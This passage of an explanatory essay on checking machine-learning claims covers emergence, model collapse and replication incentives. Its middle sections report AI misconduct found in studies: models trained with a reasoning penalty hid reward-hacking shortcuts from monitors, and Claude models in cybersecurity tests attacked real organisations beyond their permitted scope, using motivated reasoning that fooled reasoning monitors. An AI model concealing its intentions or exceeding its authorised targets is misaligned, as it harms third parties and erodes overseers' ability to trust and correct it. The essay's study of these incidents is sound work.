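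Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found in 2024 that the score depends on the probability a model gives to the few wrong options as well as to the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong options don't follow a simple trend.

Some jumps also remain under a smoother metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several tasks, including general-knowledge exams and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to rise. This happened at about the same loss for models of different sizes. The change in slope remained when they used continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct option. Grokking is a related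 case in which test loss can also fall sharply, but with longer training rather than larger models.

A third explanation, from 2025, is variation between random seeds. Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the seed, on tasks such as counting in sequences longer than any in the training data. At some sizes the scores formed two clusters, one for runs that had learned the general rule and one for runs that hadn't. The proportion of successful runs changed gradually with size, but a series with one run per size could look smooth or sudden depending on the seeds.

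An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises evenly, from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. But someone who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 10% or 90%. More than half the time, the four scores will show a single clean jump from 10% to 90%, at a size determined by luck.

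Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in language models taking a general-knowledge exam. Nobody can check for it in the largest models, because developers can't afford to train a model that large dozens of times.

The observation therefore holds for particular tasks, metrics and model families. Harsh scoring explains many of the original examples, and thresholds in the loss and differences between seeds explain some of the rest. It is still reasonable to expect surprises, but the stronger conclusion that nobody can forecast new abilities has lost much of its support. Developers who want advance warning of new abilities should give partial credit, use enough questions to detect a success rate of one in a thousand, and treat a score of zero on a hard test as weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

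### Does penalizing bad reasoning remove bad behaviour?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text, usually with another model, and sometimes find plans to cheat. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned against lowering a model's reward in training whenever such a plan appears. They reported that a model trained with this penalty kept cheating on programming tasks but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

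Google later ran into the problem in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

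The 61% is the fall in openly discussed shortcuts relative to their level without the penalty, while the other two figures are shares of the shortcuts the model took. The model left about one in nine shortcuts unmentioned before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards.

If all three figures count the same set of shortcuts, they also determine what happened to the total. For every 1,000 shortcuts without the penalty:

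| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 888 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 |

On this reading, the penalty cut the total by almost half and raised the number of hidden shortcuts by 77%. But a model can discuss a shortcut without taking it. If the 61% includes such cases, the calculation doesn't apply, and the total may have fallen less or not at all. Either way, someone who judged the run by its written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement.

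An accident is also weaker evidence than a planned experiment. To measure the effect of the penalty, engineers would train several copies of a model with it and several without, keeping everything else the same, but nobody planned such a comparison here. Other things also change during training. For example, a model that gets better at a task may write less about routine steps, which would raise the unmentioned share even without a penalty. The count of hidden shortcuts also depends on how well the check detects them from the model's actions, because any it misses are absent from both shares.

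The accident does show that ordinary engineering can produce this pattern in a company's own training, even when nobody has set up the run to look for it. The evidence that the penalty causes the hiding comes mainly from OpenAI's experiments, which compared training with and without the penalty. In those experiments, too, the penalty prevented some but not all of the cheating.

Bad plans do become rarer in the text, so the observation behind the belief is correct, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model has given up the behaviour. The advice has since reversed, and Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

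But that rule doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In late 2025 Jacob Drori and colleagues showed that penalizing only a model's final output can also make its reasoning less revealing, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when there is no sign that anyone trained the model to hide anything, as happened in a cybersecurity test at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

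### Do models misbehave in tests because they think nothing is real?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing exercises that required them to retrieve secret data from a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

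Anthropic first attributed the models' attacks on real targets to a mistaken belief that the targets were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models' reasoning regularly described the targets as simulated. If this explanation were right, the test would be mostly at fault, and a model that recognized the targets as real would presumably have stopped.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. In one case that directly contradicted the explanation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its reasoning that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Claude assumed the company was within the scope of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

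The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of cases, labelled it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

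The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The model had a fair reason to expect a simulation at first, because it had read an instruction saying that there was no internet access, and the copies had not. Other results are harder to explain that way. When the researchers paused the run soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. This share later fell to about 15%, even as evidence that the internet was real accumulated. In another test, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators wouldn't read the reply, and in 13% otherwise. Interpretability tools gave weak signs of doubts that the model did not state.

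The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident, during tests in which it had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In August, the institute's researchers had been unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

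### Replaying the incidents

Both organizations then replayed their incidents in simulation, changing what the model had read. Anthropic edited the record of the run just before an important decision. The AISI team, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited a summary instead. When a model's record gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The team took a summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran each version 25 times.

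| What Mythos 5 read | Who tested it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, just before deciding on the upload | Anthropic | Went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without them |
| One plain statement that the system it had reached was real | Anthropic | Never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before acting | Anthropic | Stopped 90% of the time |
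| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Anthropic | Stopped 40% of the time |
| 16 clarifications in the summary | Järviniemi and colleagues | Continued in all 25 runs |
| The same 16, plus a section telling it not to attack | Järviniemi and colleagues | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

In the first row, the added signs led the model to acknowledge in 88% of replays, up from 11%, that the target might be real, but its actions stayed the same. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model wrote and what it did by asking it questions separately from the task. With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the team let it continue the task from the same summary, it still attacked.

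Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on how the question is worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

They concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. As evidence, they listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave to show that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fictional future.

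All the invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and bad arguments are more likely to turn up in support of a false conclusion. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability can't be the reason.

### How far do the two analyses disagree?

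Both organizations reject the idea that Mythos 5 attacked simply because it had been fooled, and both found that evidence the situation was real changed its words more than its actions. Their findings are not fully independent, because they shared transcripts and discussed their results while they worked, but they studied different incidents and used different replay methods.

Their results seem to conflict over what happens when the model is told the truth. A single plain statement stopped the original attack in Anthropic's replays, whereas 16 clarifications made no difference in AISI's. Differences in method could explain this. Anthropic's statement was in the newest output the model had read, and the researchers measured whether the model continued by one particular route over the next few turns. AISI's clarifications were in a summary of earlier work, partway through an attack, and the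 team counted even preparations for a further attack over up to 50 turns. Anthropic's reminders lost more than half their effect within three turns, which also suggests that position matters. Putting the same sentence in both places in both scenarios would settle the question, but neither analysis reports such a test.

They differ more clearly about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training details and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but these didn't become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, and METR, an outside group, is examining its incidents separately.

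What a model believes is real still matters in some cases. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems until it recognized the name of a real company, then stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. It stopped every time if they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never if they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The model also gave up the task in every replay if its instructions offered a way to quit without penalty soon after its assigned target had gone offline. So both a mistaken belief and pressure to finish a task that has no legitimate solution left can contribute to an attack.

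The belief is correct that models often write that their targets are simulated while attacking them, but it does not explain Opus 4.7's behaviour and does not fully explain Mythos 5's. People had also concluded from it that bad behaviour in a test should be discounted if the model had written that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. They point out that OpenAI found its models suggesting that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real. The evidence about attacks all comes from cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

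A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning has the same problem. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to conclude that no real people were at risk. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour.

Newer models do better in such tests, but researchers can't yet tell how much of the improvement is real. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios similar to their incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but it mostly cited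 practical obstacles as the reason, so its score of zero may reflect limited ability more than restraint.

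## Who checks these claims, and why do corrections go unnoticed?

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute replayed their incidents because they were responsible for finding out what had happened. Nobody is responsible for checking most claims about neural networks. Rival researchers, students and volunteers check some of them, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents checked thousands more. But a correction is usually rewarded less than the original claim, and it often appears where readers of the original won't see it. Conferences have begun to make room for replications, but as of December 2026 none appears to have adopted a 2025 proposal for a refutations track.

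### What a correction earns

Machine-learning researchers build their careers mostly on papers at a few large conferences, where reviewers look for something new, and replications aren't meant to be new. In *MLRC 2026* (2026), a blog post about replication, the NeurIPS organizers acknowledge that the field's usual standard of novelty gives such work little reward. Testing a common belief is also risky, because reviewers can say that everyone already knew it if it holds, and some of them may have built their own work on it if it fails. Reviewers know how to judge a record score or a theorem, but the standards for judging experiments of this kind are still forming, according to the *Workshop description* of Sci4DL, the workshop where Kolter defended alchemy.

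*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of corrections that few people saw. One concerns Sophia, a training method that its inventors said improved on Adam. Keller Jordan found that the inventors had tuned Adam badly, so their comparison measured the tuning as well as the method. He posted the correction on Twitter but never wrote it up because, he said, the research community would not value such a publication.

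Another case is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning a passage of text into a list of numbers. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations. Tomas Mikolov, who wrote it with Quoc Le, has said publicly that Le's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments on several websites until Edward Raff and Andrew Farris did so in a 2023 paper.

Even a correction in a peer-reviewed journal can go largely unnoticed. In 2019 the MIT group that had overturned the old explanation of batch normalization published a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. The group argued that these changes exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the online journal *Distill* with adversarial examples that exploit no such patterns. His reply has 2% as many citations as the original, so most papers that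 cite the original don't direct readers to it. The citation gap somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because many people cite the original for its methods and have no reason to cite a short reply.

These cases show that corrections can go unnoticed, but they don't show how often this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues say they relied partly on anecdotes and personal experience because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on the subject.

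### Mistakes that nobody has to fix

A journal can publish an erratum or retract a paper. The largest machine-learning conferences generally have no procedure for either, so corrections are left to a paper's authors, who rarely withdraw accepted work. In 2022, ICML, a leading conference, gave an award to a paper on training models with condensed data to protect privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive one, and that one of the proofs assumed something stronger than its conclusion. They published this as a preprint, which is not officially linked to the prizewinning paper.

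An error can also spread through later work. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. A 2020 OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this moves the distribution of answers from the original, measured by a quantity called KL divergence:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is an upper bound, and it is close to the true value only if identical answers and tied scores are rare, which may well be the case for long answers. For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64, but if the model always writes the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing and the true value is zero. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model is pushed too hard towards high scores. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked whether the correct calculation changes those results.

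Catching more errors before publication would be difficult. Submissions to NeurIPS grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, which is usually too little time to prove a deep flaw.

### The model-collapse dispute

Some misleading claims come from sound experiments. In 2024 a paper in *Nature* reported that generative models degrade quickly if each is trained on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. As AI-written text spread across the internet, many people concluded that future models were doomed to degrade. Critics replied that the experiments threw away the original data at each generation. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to discarding the internet and training GPT-5 only on what GPT-4 wrote.

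A small calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a model only has to learn one number, the average of some quantity, from N real measurements with variance σ². Its expected squared error is σ²/N. It then produces N artificial measurements with the same variance, centred on its own estimate, and the next model learns from these. If each model sees only its predecessor's output, every generation adds a new error of the same size:

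error after n generations = n × σ²/N

If each model instead learns from the real measurements and all the artificial ones so far, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its error therefore moves the estimate 1/n as far and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error:

error after n generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²/N

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In 2024, Apratim Dey and David Donoho found the same limit for a wide range of statistical models.

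| What the tenth model learns from | Error compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| Only the ninth model's output | 10 |
| The real data and all nine models' output | 1.55 |
| Only the original real data | 1 |
| Ten times as much real data | 0.1 |

The critics are right that errors stop building up if the real data are kept. But the second row is worse than the third, so the artificial data did slight harm in this example. The second row is also far worse than the fourth, which has the same amount of data. *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2025 paper by Elvis Dohmatob, Julia Kempe and colleagues, makes a claim of this second kind, that even a small share of artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two camps partly mean different things by "collapse". The calculation also leaves out filtering, which matters in practice. According to another paper on Kempe's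 publication list, artificial data can replace real data at scale only if someone verifies it.

*Position* shares several authors with the studies criticizing model collapse, so its account comes from one side of the dispute. Schaeffer had posted a public comment on *Strong Model Collapse* during its review for ICLR, a third leading conference, alleging that contrary evidence had been deliberately left out. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the official handling the paper recommended rejection but was overruled, and the conference then selected it for a spotlight. They concede that such stories probably have two sides.

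### A track for refutations

Repeating the original model-collapse experiments would have confirmed them, because the conclusion followed from the assumption. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track rather than one only for replications. Researchers could submit critiques of their own or other people's conference papers. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, addresses a central claim, improves the scientific record and concerns influential work. They might also check that the criticized researchers knew about the objections and had a fair chance to respond.

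Those researchers would have a special role in the review, though the proposal doesn't specify what it would be. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper, as journals do with errata. Anonymous review might not be possible, because the evidence could include public exchanges such as bug reports. The precedent is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, also because the main track gave people too little reason to work on them.

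Schaeffer and colleagues say the track could attract nit-picking, personal attacks and coordinated campaigns against well-known researchers. Refutations can also contain errors. One team reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

The proposal would exclude submissions that only dispute who deserves credit. That might rule out one of its own examples, a blog post in which Francesco Orabona, a coauthor of the proposal, argued that the main contribution of an award-winning 2023 paper was already eight years old.

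Finding neutral reviewers may be harder than the proposal suggests, because the people best able to judge a critique are often involved in the dispute. Schaeffer's group wrote a critique of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, as a sample submission. Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers behind min-p, also appears in the proposal as a critic who had to push back against indifferent reviewers to publish a replication.

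Some important critiques already get published. NeurIPS accepted Santurkar and colleagues' test of batch normalization for its main track in 2018. In 2021 it gave an award to a study by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in reinforcement learning and found that many of the claimed improvements were not real. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques still have a harder time in review, and that some of the papers Agarwal's team examined were already six years old. They give no acceptance rates, so it isn't clear how much harder it is. Published critiques can also go unnoticed. Textbooks still teach the explanation that Santurkar's team refuted.

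### What NeurIPS adopted instead

NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers and discussed it in a panel, according to NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. NeurIPS came closest to adopting it in 2026, when it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. Joelle Pineau had started the challenge at ICLR 2018 as a small experiment in which volunteers chose a paper and tried to reproduce it. The University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge. The 2026 papers are due to be presented at the conference in Sydney, which opens on 6 December.

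NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* still describes the track as an experiment. The organizers welcome successful replications as well as failed ones, which removes some of the incentive to attack earlier work. But a paper must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year, and it does not appear in the conference proceedings. It must also concern work published since 2025, which rules out Doc2Vec, Sophia and the *Nature* paper on model collapse, along with most of the older beliefs that practitioners learn from one another.

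TMLR also gives certificates to replications. In one week of May 2026, it announced certificates for a replication of a fair decision-making method and for a study, coauthored by LeCun, of what makes certain planning systems succeed (TMLR, 2026). A journal with rolling submissions suits this work because replications don't have to compete with new methods for limited places before a deadline.

### A prize for debunking

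Workshops have been quicker to reward people who test common beliefs. Sci4DL's *Debunking Challenge* describes a competition the workshop ran at its first meeting, in December 2024. Entrants added a page to their paper explaining which common belief they were challenging, how their results conflicted with it, and how they expected the work to affect future research. They had to summarize the belief in a way that people working in the area would accept, which makes it harder to target a claim nobody holds. They could cite blogs and talks as evidence that people held the belief.

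The organizers gave examples of suitable work, including the refit of the Chinchilla scaling law and Engels's discovery that some features are circles. Three of them judged the entries by how widespread the belief was and how much the work added to understanding of it. The prize was $1,000 and a short talk.

The winners were François Charton and Kempe, who was on the other side of the model-collapse dispute. They challenged the belief that fresh training examples are always better than repeated ones. On three mathematical tasks, including finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, transformers trained for a fixed number of steps did better with a small set of examples used many times than with a larger set used once. This refutes the claim that fresh examples are always better, but the data was artificial, so it doesn't show that repetition helps with ordinary text.

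The programme published by Kadkhodaie and colleagues lists more than 70 posters. They include Zhao's early work on emergent abilities and random seeds, and Leask's early work on inserting latents from one sparse autoencoder into another. Both results are described in previous sections.

The second meeting took place at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. It still aimed to test theories and assumptions by experiment, but Sci4DL's *Challenge* describes a different competition, in which entrants use scientific understanding to improve models. Improvements are easier to judge and more useful to engineers, but researchers already had good reasons to pursue them.

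An older workshop series, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, publishes negative results. Its 2022 meeting at NeurIPS asked for papers that state a hypothesis about deep learning and then refute it by experiment. In a talk listed in the NeurIPS programme, Jeffrey Bowers criticized concluding that a network works like a brain because it predicts brain activity well. Schaeffer and colleagues had made a related criticism that year of earlier papers, which reported that networks trained to track their position develop the same kind of cells that mammals use for navigation. Schaeffer's team found that the researchers' own design choices had produced those patterns.

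### Thousands of checks in 19 days

AI agents have made checking claims much less work. In a competition described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), participants used coding agents to test the claims of that year's ICML papers between 15 July and 2 August 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part and produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

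Missing code or data and small-scale tests left many claims unsettled, so these figures don't mean that half the papers failed. The organizers also extracted an average of 16 claims per paper, so the share of false claims could be far below 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and those conflicts still have to be resolved.

The competition also offers evidence on whether rewarding refutations encourages attacks on easy targets. A confirmed claim and a falsified one each earned two points, so participants had no reason to prefer attacking papers, but they did have a reason to prefer claims they could check quickly. One participant near the top of the leaderboard published 352 logbooks. In the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge's *Falsification logbook*, that participant declared all six claims of one paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on its tables.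 The paper had reported one drop in performance as 45% when its own figures implied 35%. The error is worth correcting, but the drop was still large.

Weak checks could earn points too. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tested a paper about recommending AI agents. The test consisted of giving a language model five unrelated mathematics problems, and JIghomena expected five points for it.

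Some quick checks were more useful. In the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge's *Reproduction logbook*, the participant with 352 logbooks also examined six claims from a paper on training models to reason. Five held up. The sixth was that rewarding good reasoning steps, as well as correct answers, reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. In the released results for one set of hard problems, the shortcut rate fell from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the reward, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts also fell, from 43% to 3% or less. Although this is only one set of problems, a developer would want to know the result before copying the method.

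Li, Wei and colleagues collected complaints from the code pages of 1,149 papers and found that agents could identify many of the reported problems without running any code. When checks take so little effort, the choice of which claims to check matters more. The Debunking Challenge's rule of favouring widespread beliefs would do more than a count of claims does to discourage people from hunting for arithmetic slips.

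### The case for informal correction

A researcher can post a correction the day they find the error, whereas a paper has to wait for review. A replication submitted to TMLR in July 2025 might not be presented at NeurIPS until December 2026, although the journal could publish it much sooner. Informal correction can also be enough. Thinking Machines Lab explained in a blog post why language models' answers vary at temperature zero, and the developers of two widely used programs for serving these models adopted its solution.

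That post came with code that fixed the problem and a test anyone could run in seconds. Jordan's correction of Sophia was harder to verify, because a sceptical reader would have had to retrain language models with a better-tuned Adam. In cases like that, readers have to decide whom to trust, and on social media the person with more followers has an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers who have published flawed work can deny an informal criticism and wait for people to lose interest.

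Preprints appear quickly, stay available and can be revised. The team that criticized the defence against adversarial examples revised its preprint after finding errors in its own experiments. Those errors would have been harder to correct if the critique had first appeared in conference proceedings, so a refutations track would also need a procedure for errata in its own papers.

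## How should safety-relevant knowledge be vetted and recorded?

A mistaken belief about AI safety can lead a company to release a model it should have held back, or mislead lawmakers, whereas one about learning rates only wastes some computing time. Before anyone relies on a safety claim to release a model or write a law, a critic should see the unpublished evidence, and someone should write down what would show the claim to be wrong. Outside evaluators began to see more unpublished evidence in 2026, on terms that are still changing, but people still rarely write down what would refute a safety claim.

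The break-ins by Claude models show how a bad explanation can reach lawmakers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The transcripts belonged to Anthropic, so members of Congress could not check the explanation themselves.

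### Evidence that outsiders can't see or repeat

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Only the first is plainly a safety reason, but the two can overlap, because a company that worries about an AI race may believe that helping its rivals is dangerous as well as bad for business.

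Other evidence is public but nobody can reproduce it. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project at a time when UK AISI routinely switched on internet access in its cybersecurity tests, which it no longer does. Repeating that test would put real people at risk again, so researchers have to replay it in simulation, where signs of a test may change the model's behavior. Cost is another obstacle, because comparing two training methods reliably can take many runs, and a company usually trains its largest model once.

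### What existing records leave out

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. The accompanying paper reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the loss diverged, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier point. Readers can follow what went wrong and what the team tried next, which research papers seldom show. But the logbook is weak evidence of which remedies worked, because the team did not have the compute to restart from the same point both with and without the lower rate.

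Before running an experiment, researchers at Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, open a public page that states what they want to find out. They later attach the code and results. This keeps failed experiments on record and makes it harder to invent a purpose for an experiment after seeing its results.

A company with secrets could copy part of this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each plan. A hash is a short code that anyone with the file can recompute but that reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. If the company later showed a reviewer the plan, a matching hash would prove that nobody had changed the plan since the hash was published. The reviewer would also have to ask about every other hash the company had published, since the company could register ten plans and show only the one that turned out well.

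Tuning playbooks record advice but mostly omit the experiments behind it. Google researchers' *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023) usefully divides the settings in an experiment into those whose effect one wants to measure, those one must retune to make the comparison fair, and those one holds fixed. This clarifies a conclusion's scope, because every fixed setting becomes a condition on it. Sophia's inventors failed to retune the second group properly when they compared their optimizer with a badly tuned Adam.

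Forum posts on AI safety often open with an "epistemic status" line, in which the writer says how confident they are and how much work they did. Anthropic's interpretability team similarly asks readers to treat its informal updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. These warnings are honest and easy to write, but they get lost when someone repeats the result without them, and few people go back to a post two years later to lower their stated confidence.

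Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it, and they choose what to test and what to mention. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This matters to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the 81-page system card does not mention it.

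A risk report goes further and argues for a conclusion. Anthropic published its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as a trial in October 2025, along with one internal review and one outside review. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims, so a critic can say exactly which step fails. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. This is the old belief about emergence, used here as a reason to doubt the company's own conclusion. Of the records described here, this report comes closest to what people need to make a safety decision.

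California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). As enacted, the Californian law exempts these reports from public-records requests and provides only for anonymized public summaries.

Such deadlines are good for recording observations but bad for explaining them. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the Claude break-ins within weeks, but not the facts it had reported. A first report would do better to leave the cause blank or list possible causes than to offer the most likely explanation.

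### What METR's reviews found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has become the main outside reviewer of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

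A reader who hears only that METR agreed will miss most of this. A conclusion that the risk is low because a model lacks certain abilities no longer holds once a later model acquires them, whereas one based on working safeguards might still apply to the later model.

The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report could not have made that correction.

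An earlier review by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim, in its February report, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. The evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. In both cases, the company may well have been right, but its argument did not show that it was.

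In November METR published two more reviews, after much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

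The unpublished material was less reassuring than the published version in both October and November. These cases are a reason to treat a public safety report as an optimistic summary until somebody has read the rest, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

The terms of METR's work changed a good deal in the autumn:

| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did |
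|---|---|---|---|
| September, on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, 10 working days with the model | Could review and edit it | Put the agreed text in its system card |
| October, on misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it | Redacted nothing |
| November, on research speed | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

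METR (2026) describes the September work as an unpaid, preliminary assessment. The November terms let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

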